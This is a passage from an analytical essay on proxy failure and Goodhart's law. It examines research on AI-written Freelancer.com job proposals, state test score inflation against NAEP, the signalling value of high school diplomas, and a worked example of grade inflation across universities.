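A larger error doesn't prove that phone use had become less informative, because the researchers kept each formula fixed. A new constant would have corrected for any change that everyone made equally. For income, such a shared change doesn't seem to have been the main problem. People who saw the formula made on average about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in normal weeks. Under the standard rule, those changes add only about 13 cents to a payment, but the typical error was 63 cents higher when people could see that rule than when they couldn't. Most of the increase must therefore come from differences in how people responded, or from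 chance. The changes in behaviour are uncertain, so this is only weak evidence of lost information.

The result still supports treating signalling as a case of proxy failure, in the modest sense that signals are liable to it. Ordinary phone use was a cue, and it became a worse basis for payment once people knew how the app rewarded it. But a receiver who expected this could prevent part of the damage. The comparison covers only accuracy, not the time and airtime that participants spent to look rich.

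### Job applications after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs, such as building a web page, and send a written proposal with each bid. Employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so anything that helps them tell applicants apart is valuable. Until recently, a proposal tailored to the job showed that the applicant had at least read the posting.

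Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* draws on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it fitted the job, and they marked down near-copies of the same worker's other proposals. They measured effort by the time between opening the posting and applying, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the job website gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored proposal for them.

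| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in a bid that helps as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in score when a worker doubles the time spent | +0.4 | +0.3 without the website's tool, −0.2 with it |
| Change in the chance of finishing the job with five stars, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None |

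The last row matters most for Goodhart's law because it shows that, among the workers hired, a better proposal no longer predicted better work. Without that result, employers might have stopped paying for good proposals merely out of suspicion, while the proposals were as informative as ever. The later estimate rests on only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to make a link even a third as strong as the old one unlikely. One weakness is that nobody can observe how well the rejected applicants would have done.

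The time that workers spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before. So the quality that employers wanted to know about was still there, but the proposals no longer revealed it. Their scores had become less informative, not just higher. The scores also varied more than before, so the proposals hadn't all become alike, but this variation now revealed little about the worker.

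Applications became a less informative signal to employers after ChatGPT's release, but this did not reduce waste, because applicants seem to have spent more time on them in total. Before the release, the average job attracted 29 applications that took about 1.5 minutes each, or a little over 40 minutes altogether. Afterwards it attracted 63 applications that took about 1.1 minutes each, or nearly 70 minutes altogether. These totals are rough because the timing data cover only some of the applications, and AI may not be the only reason for the increase.

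Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers whose membership plans included the AI tool with workers whose plans didn't, using 5.8 million bids from eight months of 2023. Access to the tool made proposals more similar to the job postings, and workers whose earlier proposals had been the least tailored gained most. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and a private reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent.

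The correlation between tailoring and replies also fell for proposals that workers wrote without the tool. Employers couldn't tell these from proposals written with it, so people who still did their own tailoring lost much of the benefit. The correlation fell more among experienced employers. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. This is sensible, but it may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch.

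AI may do less damage to signals where employers read selectively. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardised sections, which influence recruiters less. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more highly.

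Galdin and Silbert estimated how employers and workers would fare if employers could learn nothing from proposals. They fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when applicants can compete only on price. Wages fall by 5 per cent. Employers end up very slightly better off, because the lower wages more than make up for the weaker workers.

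So even when the employers' proxy fails completely, the losers in this model are mainly the able workers. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. It also estimates workers' ability from their bids and effort, without testing it.

The study supports distinctness before ChatGPT and liability after it. In the nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, a 3-point better proposal raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30 to 40 per cent, with no sign of decline. Workers had good reason to aim at this signal, yet it kept predicting good work, so rewarding it was not enough to make it fail. It failed when a new technology let people produce a tailored proposal without the effort that had made it informative. This is still proxy failure as John and colleagues define it, because workers had a reason to use the technology only while employers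 rewarded the result.

### Gains on tests that matter and tests that don't

To find out whether higher school test scores reflect more learning, researchers compare the gains on a test that matters to schools with the gains on one that nobody has much reason to prepare for. If pupils know more mathematics, they should do better on both. Tes reports that the education researcher Daniel Koretz made the first empirical study of *score inflation*, in which scores rise more than learning does, in the United States in 1991. Koretz says a test can be high-stakes without formal rewards or penalties, as long as teachers think the scores are what will matter for them.

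The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the 1991 study didn't name its school district or tests, and that Koretz and his colleagues blame coaching for the score inflation and leave out deliberate cheating by teachers. The first objection is fair, because others can't easily check such a study. The second matters a great deal for schools but less for Goodhart's law, because coaching and cheating can both raise scores without raising knowledge.

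Later comparisons, which name the tests, use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils in every state and has few consequences for schools. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Brian Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. In the largest recent comparison, *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) matched 628 two-year changes in states' own test results with changes on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years and any state that had changed its test in between.

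On average, scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations on the states' tests and by only 0.014 on NAEP. From 2015 onwards, scores rose by 0.041 on the states' tests and fell slightly on NAEP. But states that reported bigger gains on their own tests also tended to have bigger true gains on NAEP. After allowing for known measurement error, the correlation was 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 from 2015. The true correlation could be higher, because the states' figures probably contain errors that nobody has measured.

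So the gains were inflated but not worthless, and how useful they are depends on how one reads them. Suppose an official wants to know how much a state's pupils have really improved on NAEP, and has only the state's own test. reardon and colleagues' estimates from 2015 onwards give these typical errors, in standard deviations:

| How the official uses the state's result | Typical error |
|---|---|
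| Takes the reported gain at face value | 0.087 |
| Subtracts the average inflation | 0.072 |
| Ignores it and assumes the average NAEP change | 0.032 |
| Starts from the average NAEP change and adjusts it slightly for the state's result | 0.025 |

An official who believes the reported gains does much worse than one who ignores them. The most accurate method gives the reported gains a small weight, similar to Frankel and Kartik's advice about scores that people can game. Subtracting the average inflation helps only a little, because the gap between the tests varies by state. It also varies over time, from about zero in 2011–13 to 0.085 in 2013–15, although the second figure is based on only 26 comparisons.

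Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because the states' tests and NAEP cover somewhat different material. Pupils may have improved on what their state teaches without improving as much on NAEP. reardon and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one cause. They also have no figures from before there was pressure to raise scores on the states' tests, so the imperfect correlation can't show how much less informative that pressure made the scores.

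Officials also wanted testing to make pupils learn more, and it may have done so slightly. Education Week (2011) described a National Academies study which found that holding schools accountable under the federal No Child Left Behind Act had raised scores on outside tests by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, mostly in elementary mathematics. The states' tests are therefore a case of partial proxy failure, which supports inclusion. However, they resemble the Hanoi bounty more than Spence's degrees, because officials wanted to change what schools did as well as identify the good ones.

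### What a diploma is worth by itself

Spence's model predicts that employers will pay for a qualification even if its holder learned nothing useful while earning it. This is hard to test because people with more schooling have usually also learned more. To avoid this problem, Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared American pupils who barely passed the exam required for a diploma with pupils who barely failed it. The two groups should be almost equally able and have had much the same lessons, but those who passed could get the diploma. If employers use the diploma as a signal, the pupils who barely passed should earn more.

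They earned little or no more. In the 2010 version of their paper, Martorell and Clark used records from Florida and Texas to rule out a premium larger than five or six per cent. A premium of three or four per cent would still matter to the people who get it, but the data rule out one as large as the raw earnings gap between people with and without diplomas. In Spence's schooling example, by contrast, a worker who just missed the requirement would earn half as much as one who just met it.

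Clark (2010), in *School qualifications*, concludes that the diploma is only a weak signal of productivity. The result applies to pupils near the pass mark, many of whom had failed the exam at least once before, and it may not hold for university degrees. It also doesn't show whether people with diplomas are more able on average. They may well be, and employers may learn about ability in other ways, such as from an interview or the first few weeks of work.

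Employers in this study hardly seem to reward the diploma, so the results support neither the idea that it is a costly but honest signal nor the idea that it has failed as a proxy. They do show that a large difference in pay between people with and without a qualification is not enough to prove that employers are responding to a signal.

### Why Princeton couldn't stop grade inflation alone

Employers seem to care about university grades, or at least students and universities believe they do. Critics of Princeton's abandoned attempt to stop grade inflation feared it would hurt students' job prospects.

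An example shows why the critics could have been right even if Princeton's grades had become more informative. Suppose there are ten universities of equal size, and student ability at each is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Nine universities give an A to their top 80 per cent, and the tenth gives an A only to its top 40 per cent. Employers know the average ability of graduates with each grade, but not how each university grades.

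Employers will then take an A to mean an ability of about 61 and any lower grade to mean 15. If a student at the strict university has an ability of 50, they will assume it is 15, though she would have got an A anywhere else. The university's best students have an average ability of 80, but employers still take them for 61. On average, employers underestimate the strict university's students by about 17 points and overestimate everyone else by about 2.

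If employers knew how each university graded, they would judge both groups correctly on average, and their average squared error would be 233 for the strict university's students and 433 for the others. So strict grading can give employers better information and still harm the students, because what an A means depends on how all the universities grade. Frankel and Kartik's college can commit to giving a test less weight because it decides how to use the scores, whereas Princeton could decide which grades to give but not how employers would read them.

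Grade inflation loses information because no grade is higher than an A. If universities could keep adding higher grades, grades could rise without losing information. This makes grade inflation a plausible case of proxy failure, which favours inclusion. But Princeton's retreat is evidence about universities' incentives, not about how much less employers learned from grades. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how well grades predicted graduates' work before and after the inflation.

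An agreement among all ten universities to give an A to only 40 per cent of their students would be hard to maintain. If one of them quietly went back to 80 per cent, employers would overestimate its students by about 17 points on average.
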